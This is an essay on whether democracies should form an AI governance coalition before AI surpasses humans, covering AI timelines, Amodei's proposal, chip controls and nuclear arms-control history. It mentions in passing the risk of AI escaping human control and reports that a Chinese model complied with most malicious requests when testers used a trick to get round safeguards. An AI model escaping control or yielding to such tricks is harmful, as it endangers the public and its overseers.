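# International governance of AI among democracies, and whether it should begin before AI surpasses human intelligence

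## The question, the terms and how close advanced AI is

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and institutions through which states try to manage the technology together. People disagree about whether democracies have enough interests in common to need shared AI rules and institutions, and about whether these should exist before AI surpasses human intelligence or can wait until afterwards.

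Both disputes continue in late 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies. The British government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and Saudi Arabia, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The choice of members also affects the timing, since a few similar states can usually agree sooner than a large mixed group, though their agreement binds fewer developers.

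### What "surpassing human intelligence" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people who use the term disagree about how much that takes. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as devising a scientific theory or composing a symphony, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses a definition close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test," in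 which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to derive general relativity. A system could therefore qualify as minimal AGI under Legg's definition and still fall well short of Hassabis's.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. This could begin before AGI arrives, because a system might be superb at designing AI while remaining poor at many other kinds of work.

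"Before AI surpasses humans" does not refer to a single date, because AI surpasses people at different tasks at different times. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described AI performance as "jagged", according to the summary in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a government that wants rules in place "before" AI surpasses humans still has to choose which abilities it means. The deadline passed in 2025 for competition mathematics at the level of a gifted eighteen-year-old, but it is still ahead for superintelligence. Between the two is the point at which AI does AI research better than people do, which could make later milestones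 arrive sooner.

### What an arrangement can compel

States can cooperate in ways that range from signing a declaration to running a shared research institute. A declaration, the lightest form, is a statement of intent. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union joined one on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but it placed no legal duties on them. A reporting scheme goes a little further. Companies or governments receive the same questions, and their answers are published so that outsiders can compare them. Unless a law backs the scheme, a company can decline to take part or give vague answers.

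A standards body writes tests and procedures, which are binding only when a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. Hassabis has proposed one for the United States, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for review before release. Later, they could be required to pass a review before selling a model. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared this proposal with two other plans by heads of AI companies.

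A treaty is binding, which means that the states that ratify it owe one another a legal duty to comply. It usually affects companies only once a government has written it into domestic law. Most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. If a party stays in and cheats, there is no world police force to make it comply, but the others can retaliate, or sue if both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction.

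An agency has staff, a budget and delegated powers, and a national agency's powers can be very strong. Amodei wants an American agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release from its first day. An international agency has only the powers its members grant it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states and can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, but the only penalties it can impose itself are withdrawing its assistance and a member's privileges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a US-led forum based on that agency but with a different means of enforcement. In the plan Axios describes, the forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance.

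In a joint laboratory, member states pool money, researchers and compute (the computing power used to train AI). CERN, the European particle physics center, is the usual comparison. A joint laboratory controls what it builds and who gets the results, but it has no authority over other laboratories unless a separate treaty grants it.

How well an AI rule works depends partly on whether it is legally binding, but also on whether regulators can check compliance. The London think tank Chatham House argues that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models independently, and so rely on what developers report or agree to show them. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Still, voluntary rules sometimes attract wide compliance. Most major AI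 companies have agreed to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act.

### Which states count as democracies

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden classifies countries every year. It defines an electoral democracy as a country that holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects freedom of speech and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. For the first time in over fifty years, it does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. The country is now an electoral democracy, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*.

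For AI, the electoral standard is more useful than the liberal one. The liberal standard would exclude the United States, home to most frontier AI companies, and leave a coalition of middle powers such as Canada, France and Japan, which have influence but do not lead AI development. Even the electoral standard would exclude India, which Western diplomats routinely call the world's largest democracy. V-Dem rates India an electoral autocracy, according to The Wire's *India Remains an Electoral Autocracy, Slips Five Places on Liberal Democracy Index*. V-Dem also lists Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among ten countries that have newly begun to slide toward autocracy, so a coalition meant to last for decades would need a rule for members that stop qualifying.

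No existing organization matches V-Dem's list:

- The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU also taking part. All seven are democracies by the electoral standard, but the group leaves out South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines.
- The OECD, an economic organization of some forty mostly rich countries, includes those three. It also includes Turkey, which V-Dem has for years classed as an autocracy.
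- The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has 46 members. Turkey and Azerbaijan belong to it. The United States, Canada and Japan do not, though the Council can open its treaties to them.

Taiwan, a democracy whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, belongs to none of the three. Diplomatic texts often refer to "like-minded" states, but the term has no membership list. Whoever convenes the meeting decides which states count, and they need not all be democracies. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains, is based on "shared interests" in security and economic advantage, which Chatham House contrasts with the democratic principles that once tied the United States to Europe.

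### How close advanced AI is

Three American-owned laboratories lead the field in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The nearest Chinese competition comes from open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo.

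Those figures cover only public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the gap to the true frontier larger. The gap also changes from month to month. In October, Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Kimi scored 55 on a separate index, ahead of strong models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By December 4, Kimi trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

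METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

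The speed-up looks fairly solid, but its cause is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The share due to AI is even harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning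 models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on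 a factor of roughly ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

People still direct the research, so this is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, meaning that the pace has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models.

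On the same day, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

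Their methods vary, but METR's assessment influenced the result most. They read it as implying that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure alone. Uncertainty in METR's assessment therefore makes the forecast uncertain too, and the group warns of possible modeling errors because it published in haste.

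On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI, meaning AI that matches most people, arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The AI Futures Project's figure is similar but applies to a higher bar, AI that beats the best people. In the earlier interview that The Decoder covered, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If that interval still holds, Legg and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how quickly AI goes from ordinary human ability to expert ability and beyond. Hassabis, who uses the more demanding definition, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports.

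Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of AI progress and found that specialist forecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower advances than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

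## Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that democracies form a global coalition to build AI according to their common values and draw in the rest of the world over time. He argues that AI may soon be any nation's main source of military and economic power. If current trends last another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". With 100 million such geniuses, a government could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research, and still have most left for intelligence and science. A state even three years behind might then be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

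Three years is a long gap by present standards, since the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed model by only about three months. For a three-month gap to matter as much as a three-year gap does now, progress would have to become twelve times as fast, and METR estimates only a doubling at Anthropic.

Amodei also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the month before, that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they can go. Automated systems might carry out orders that police and soldiers sometimes refuse.

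The coalition would have six goals:

- Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. This would mean tightening American export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology to foreigners) and persuading allies to adopt similar ones.
- They would coordinate their rules on AI's risks, so that companies face compatible standards and regulators learn from one another.
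- They would spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, for example by aligning how they approve new drugs, and help bring the benefits to developing countries.
- They would defend one another with AI and against hostile AI, and make sure that together they produce enough drones, cyberdefenses and classified computing.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
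- They would coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

Amodei puts chips first because he thinks whoever has more of them can build the best models. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he explained why cheap Chinese models had not changed his mind. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but at any moment whoever had more chips could still train a better model. On this view, cheap Chinese models reflect costs that are falling for everyone, and the side with more chips stays ahead.

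The coalition would grow by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage. It would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits. Amodei hopes that the whole world would eventually join. If it does not, he wants democracies to be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not propose a secretariat, a voting rule, inspectors or a procedure for expelling a member, so the coalition is closer to a trade bloc with shared policies than to an agency. He and Demis Hassabis took the idea of a US-led alliance to a closed lunch with G7 leaders that same month. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome.

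### Why Amodei wants it now

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought binding regulation was premature because of the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written too soon might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together into attacks. He now wants an American agency to have the power to block releases, based on independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would still hold off on harsher measures, like those for nuclear materials, until AI looks that dangerous.

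Amodei's rule for safety regulation is to act on each danger once there is good evidence of it. The coalition's supply-chain policy, by contrast, has to come before the most powerful systems exist. Denying chips to a state gives the coalition leverage only while that state cannot make its own, and a government that already has a "country of geniuses" needs little from the coalition. Anthropic estimated in May that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and warned that the opportunity might not last. This is a strong argument for agreeing on chip controls early but a weaker one for agreeing on detailed safety rules early, and Amodei's own history with regulation shows why.

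### His commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit from much of this. The company filed a draft for a stock market listing the same month the essay came out (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Chip controls hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's, and they leave the chips that cannot go to China available to American buyers.

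*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a paper by two scholars at Fudan University in China, also argues that because Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing, a law requiring it would cost the company little while burdening start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Anthropic's plan would mostly avoid that burden. According to The Decoder, the rules would cover only developers that train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups and no ordinary university department would be covered.

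Some of Anthropic's positions have also cost it money. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for the company that it had stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fudan University's scholars take this as a warning about tying a business to national strategy. Amodei's stake is a good reason to check his claims about China against other sources, but it is not evidence of whether the coalition would work.

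### Which common interests need democracies

The six goals serve at least four different interests, and most of them do not depend on how a country chooses its government.

Avoiding catastrophe is the broadest goal. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would infect people in Beijing as readily as people in Boston, and an AI system that escaped human control would endanger both cities too. A safety pact's value depends on whether its members control frontier developers or large amounts of compute. A pact among Norway, Uruguay and New Zealand, all democracies, would achieve almost nothing, whereas one between the United States and China would cover nearly every frontier developer.

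Countries do not need to be democracies to adopt compatible rules for companies, either. Amodei models his regulator on the American aviation authority, yet the international body that sets aviation standards has 193 member states, including China and Russia. Its members need competent regulators but do not need to hold free elections. Coordinating economic support depends mainly on how closely countries trade. However, regulators who test whether a model can help build a biological weapon will share the results only with governments they trust. Even then, trust depends more on whether countries are allies than on whether they are democracies.

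Security against autocracies does not necessarily require a coalition made up only of democracies. A government can oppress its own people without threatening its neighbors, and elected governments have started wars. Countries have usually chosen military allies more for sharing an enemy than for holding elections. Portugal, for example, was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949. But a coalition that supplies its members with advanced chips has to consider how members might use them in twenty years. Anthropic argues that governments accountable to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. Those checks make a democracy a safer partner for as long as it remains one.

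Protection from repression at home is the interest most closely tied to democracy, since an autocracy could not join in good faith without giving up part of how it rules. It is also the area where the proposed members have the most to change. Amodei suggests that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous ones domestically. He would stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could not otherwise collect, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He makes these proposals for the United States, which he says still permits the data purchases. As the coalition's leading member, it would therefore have to change its own laws to meet the standard it set for others.

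It is also unclear who would hold the coalition to that standard. Members "must have safeguards" but also keep full authority over their own affairs, and some likely members, including the United States, are already sliding toward autocracy by V-Dem's measure. Amodei addressed the danger from within in January 2026, when he argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But citizens want protection from such uses more reliably than their governments do, which is a reason to agree on it early, while courts and voters can still hold the signing governments to it.

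### A worked example

States that share a danger may still fail to act on it. In an invented example, each of three states can spend 4 on precautions that cut the chance of a shared disaster by 3 percentage points. Each state would lose 100 in the disaster, so one state's precautions are worth 3 to each of the three.

| States taking precautions | Gain to every state | Cost to each participant | Net result for a participant | Net result for a state outside |
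|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Three | 9 | 4 | 5 | – |

A state acting alone would give up 4 to gain 3, so it declines. If two states agree to act together, each gives up 4 to gain 6. This is the basic case for a coalition, and it holds even if the third state doesn't join.

Caution may also slow the two members down and let the outsider catch up or pull ahead. If the ground each member loses is worth L, the pact leaves each with 6 − 4 − L, so it benefits them only when L is below 2. If all three join, no outsider can gain ground, and each gives up 4 and gains 9.

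The third state does better by staying out of the pact, where it gets 6 without taking precautions, than by joining, where it nets 5. It will join only if membership brings some other advantage worth more than 1, such as access to chips. If the outsider also gains all the ground that the two members lose, the advantage must be worth more than 1 + 2L, which is 4 when L is 1.5. Amodei's plan to reward members and penalize outsiders is a sensible response to this problem. Members also have a reason to cheat, because one that secretly skips its precautions saves 4 and loses only 3. A pact therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

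Among other simplifications, the example treats the three states as equal. One of them may have a far more reckless AI industry than the others, and its precautions would then reduce the risk by much more than 3 points. The example also assumes that the risks from each state simply add up. If a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, precautions by two states may reduce the risk only slightly while the third takes none.

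Whether a pact is needed also depends on the size of the disaster. If each state's loss would exceed about 133, a state gains by taking precautions even if the others don't, so no pact is necessary, leaving L aside. If the loss would be less than about 44, precautions are not worth taking even if all three states take them. People who believe AI could kill everyone should therefore expect a well-informed government to act alone, unless it fears falling behind.

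The main question is therefore how large L is, and it is probably not fixed. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei believes AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. On that view, L is small until the lead runs out and then becomes very large. There are reasons to think the lead is large enough to allow a slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calculates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and concludes that slowing down to take precautions may reduce its overall speed little or not at all. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. However, the gap between the two countries' public models is small, and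 Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its compute in one project while the United States could not.

### Verification and legitimacy

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute two days after Amodei's essay, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomes the essay's call for binding regulation but finds its international proposals unconvincing. Ryan argues that managing a global risk requires verification "where the risks actually sit" and legitimacy, meaning that states expected to follow the rules have had some part in writing them. In Ryan's view, a closed group of democracies struggles to provide either.

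The coalition would start in a better position on verification than Ryan allows. With the United States as a member, it could examine most of the world's strongest models. It would also control most of the chips, and a state that cannot buy many chips cannot secretly train many large models.

The rest of the risk is in China, and Anthropic's own evidence suggests that it is considerable. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results in 2025. In an American government test, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can remove any safeguards they have. If a coalition regulator blocked a model because it could help terrorists, and the three-month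 gap held for that ability, a downloadable Chinese model could offer the same help about three months later. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for a bigger lead, but they support Ryan's point at least as well.

Inviting every country would not solve the problem by itself. Nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspection system. Ryan raises this case as the best counter-argument. Members negotiated for a decade over how to verify compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that difficult verification needs an early start. The episode also shows that a democracy can block inspections, and here it was the country that would lead Amodei's coalition. The nuclear treaties that Ryan prefers as a model included rivals from the beginning.

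The objection that the coalition would lack legitimacy is harder for Amodei to answer. He mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defenses and health systems that could not cope with an engineered epidemic. His reply is that the coalition would expand gradually. The strongest version of this reply is that a small group can write workable rules quickly and that others will accept them if the benefits are large enough. The European Union grew this way, from six members to twenty-seven, and each new member adopted a large body of existing law. But new EU members also received votes, commissioners and seats in its parliament. Amodei offers later members chips and access to markets in exchange for meeting "the coalition's standards", but doesn't mention giving them a say in revising those standards. He could fix this while keeping the coalition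 by promising every member an equal part in writing future rules.

Amodei has also engaged with the wider world. He was due to brief the UN Security Council in September 2026, alongside Sam Altman and others (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*). Ryan wants much more: a General Assembly process on verification before the next big advance in AI, a central role for the most exposed states in setting standards, inspection methods that work between rivals, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be more legitimate than Amodei's coalition, but it is hard to see how it would be ready in time. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, the General Assembly would have about a year. A coalition could at least begin with the states that already agree.

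### Whether denying chips speeds up the race

Restricting chip sales may be both the coalition's most powerful measure and its most dangerous, because it gives a state that cannot buy chips a reason to learn to make them, and a reason to hurry if it expects to fall behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American policy after 2021 combined slowing China down with helping American companies reach AGI first. Many policymakers treated AGI as a race that the first to arrive would win, which made caution seem like a way to lose.

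Anthropic responds that China was spending heavily on its own chips years before the United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, and it sees little evidence that the controls have helped China catch up. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a close race is more dangerous than one with a comfortable leader, because companies skip safety tests to release sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead leaves time for testing and regulation.

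The figures on chips are fairly persuasive for the next few years, although they come from a company that campaigns for the controls, and Chinese chips can fall as a share of Nvidia's growing output while still increasing in number. The argument that a lead over China allows caution has a bigger gap, because nothing in the June proposal obliges anyone to use the lead that way. The three leading laboratories also compete with one another, and would continue to even if China were ten years behind.

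By September Amodei had taken steps to close part of this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. His plan began with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and would need government support. This plan is better than the June one because he explains what the lead is for.

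It is unclear how China would react to being kept behind. Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it had little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Four years of chip controls have provoked nothing like this, which is somewhat reassuring, but China has stayed within months of the frontier throughout, so nobody has seen how it behaves when it is falling decisively behind. Tone may also matter. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". That seems a smaller obstacle than the chip controls, since governments often negotiate with states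 they denounce.

Anthropic believes that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would ever accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to sharply restrict trade unless China joins a mutual agreement. Such a threat can work because China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing.

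In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does about safety, they may preserve a lead, but they give China no reason to cooperate. Under the June plan, China could in principle get chips by joining the coalition, but it would first have to give up AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party is very unlikely to do. Gradual enlargement can therefore bring in Brazil or Indonesia much more easily than China, the outsider whose precautions matter most. The obvious remedy is to separate the goals by opening the safety rules to any state that accepts inspection, while reserving mutual defense for allies. The coalition would then have to decide whether to trade any chips for Chinese compliance, which Amodei has so far opposed.

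## Nuclear control after 1945 and the case for starting early

The United States has once before had to choose between keeping a technological lead and trading it for a rival's compliance. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of nuclear technology. The offer failed, and a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons did not come into force until 1970. People who want to start governing AI early often cite this history, though parts of it support their opponents' case.

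### A single owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. In less than eight weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would not work. Bombs and power stations need the same mines and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with its material. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, all as well informed as the people running it, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want the job. They also thought that fear of a neighbor's cheating would push governments to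 cheat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Only the Authority would research atomic explosives, so that no government would know more about them than it did. Countries and companies could still do most other research, make medical isotopes and run some power reactors, under license.

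Giving the Authority sole ownership of uranium mines would make cheating easier to spot, because any other mine would be a violation. If governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to discover where the ore went. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain much of an advantage over the others.

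*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that any plan for international control would probably end the American nuclear monopoly sooner, though the consultants expected it to end anyway.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented the plan to the UN on June 14, 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working.

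### Why the two governments could not agree

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then discuss how to check compliance, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each side proposed an order of steps that favored itself. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the plan required it to show both at once. The Soviet plan would have required the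 United States to destroy its bombs on trust, while it was sending its soldiers home and relying on those bombs to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto, which mattered less. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Council decided.

On December 30 the UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan then died because the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to bind, could veto it in the Security Council. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that even America's friends Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. Also in 1946, Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear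 secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and went on to make its own.

A fairer offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's recollection forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Together the two countries had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

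These talks are a poor test of starting early, because they began after one side had built the weapon and used it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before the bomb existed. Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk. Soviet spies were already passing on secrets from the project, so Bohr's plan would have revealed less than it seemed. Stalin might well have refused a deal anyway, but neither side would have had a monopoly to give up. If the most dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, the world is closer to the situation in 1944, when Bohr made his proposal, than to the one Baruch faced after the war.

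### The agency and the treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formed in July 1957, with both superpowers as members. It had far less power than the Authority proposed in 1946. It helped countries with civilian nuclear technology and checked that they did not use this help to make weapons, but it did not own the world's uranium, and most countries could keep their other facilities closed to it.

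By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs, and President Kennedy had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union now shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. It came into force in March 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Every other country that joined gave up nuclear weapons, gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material.

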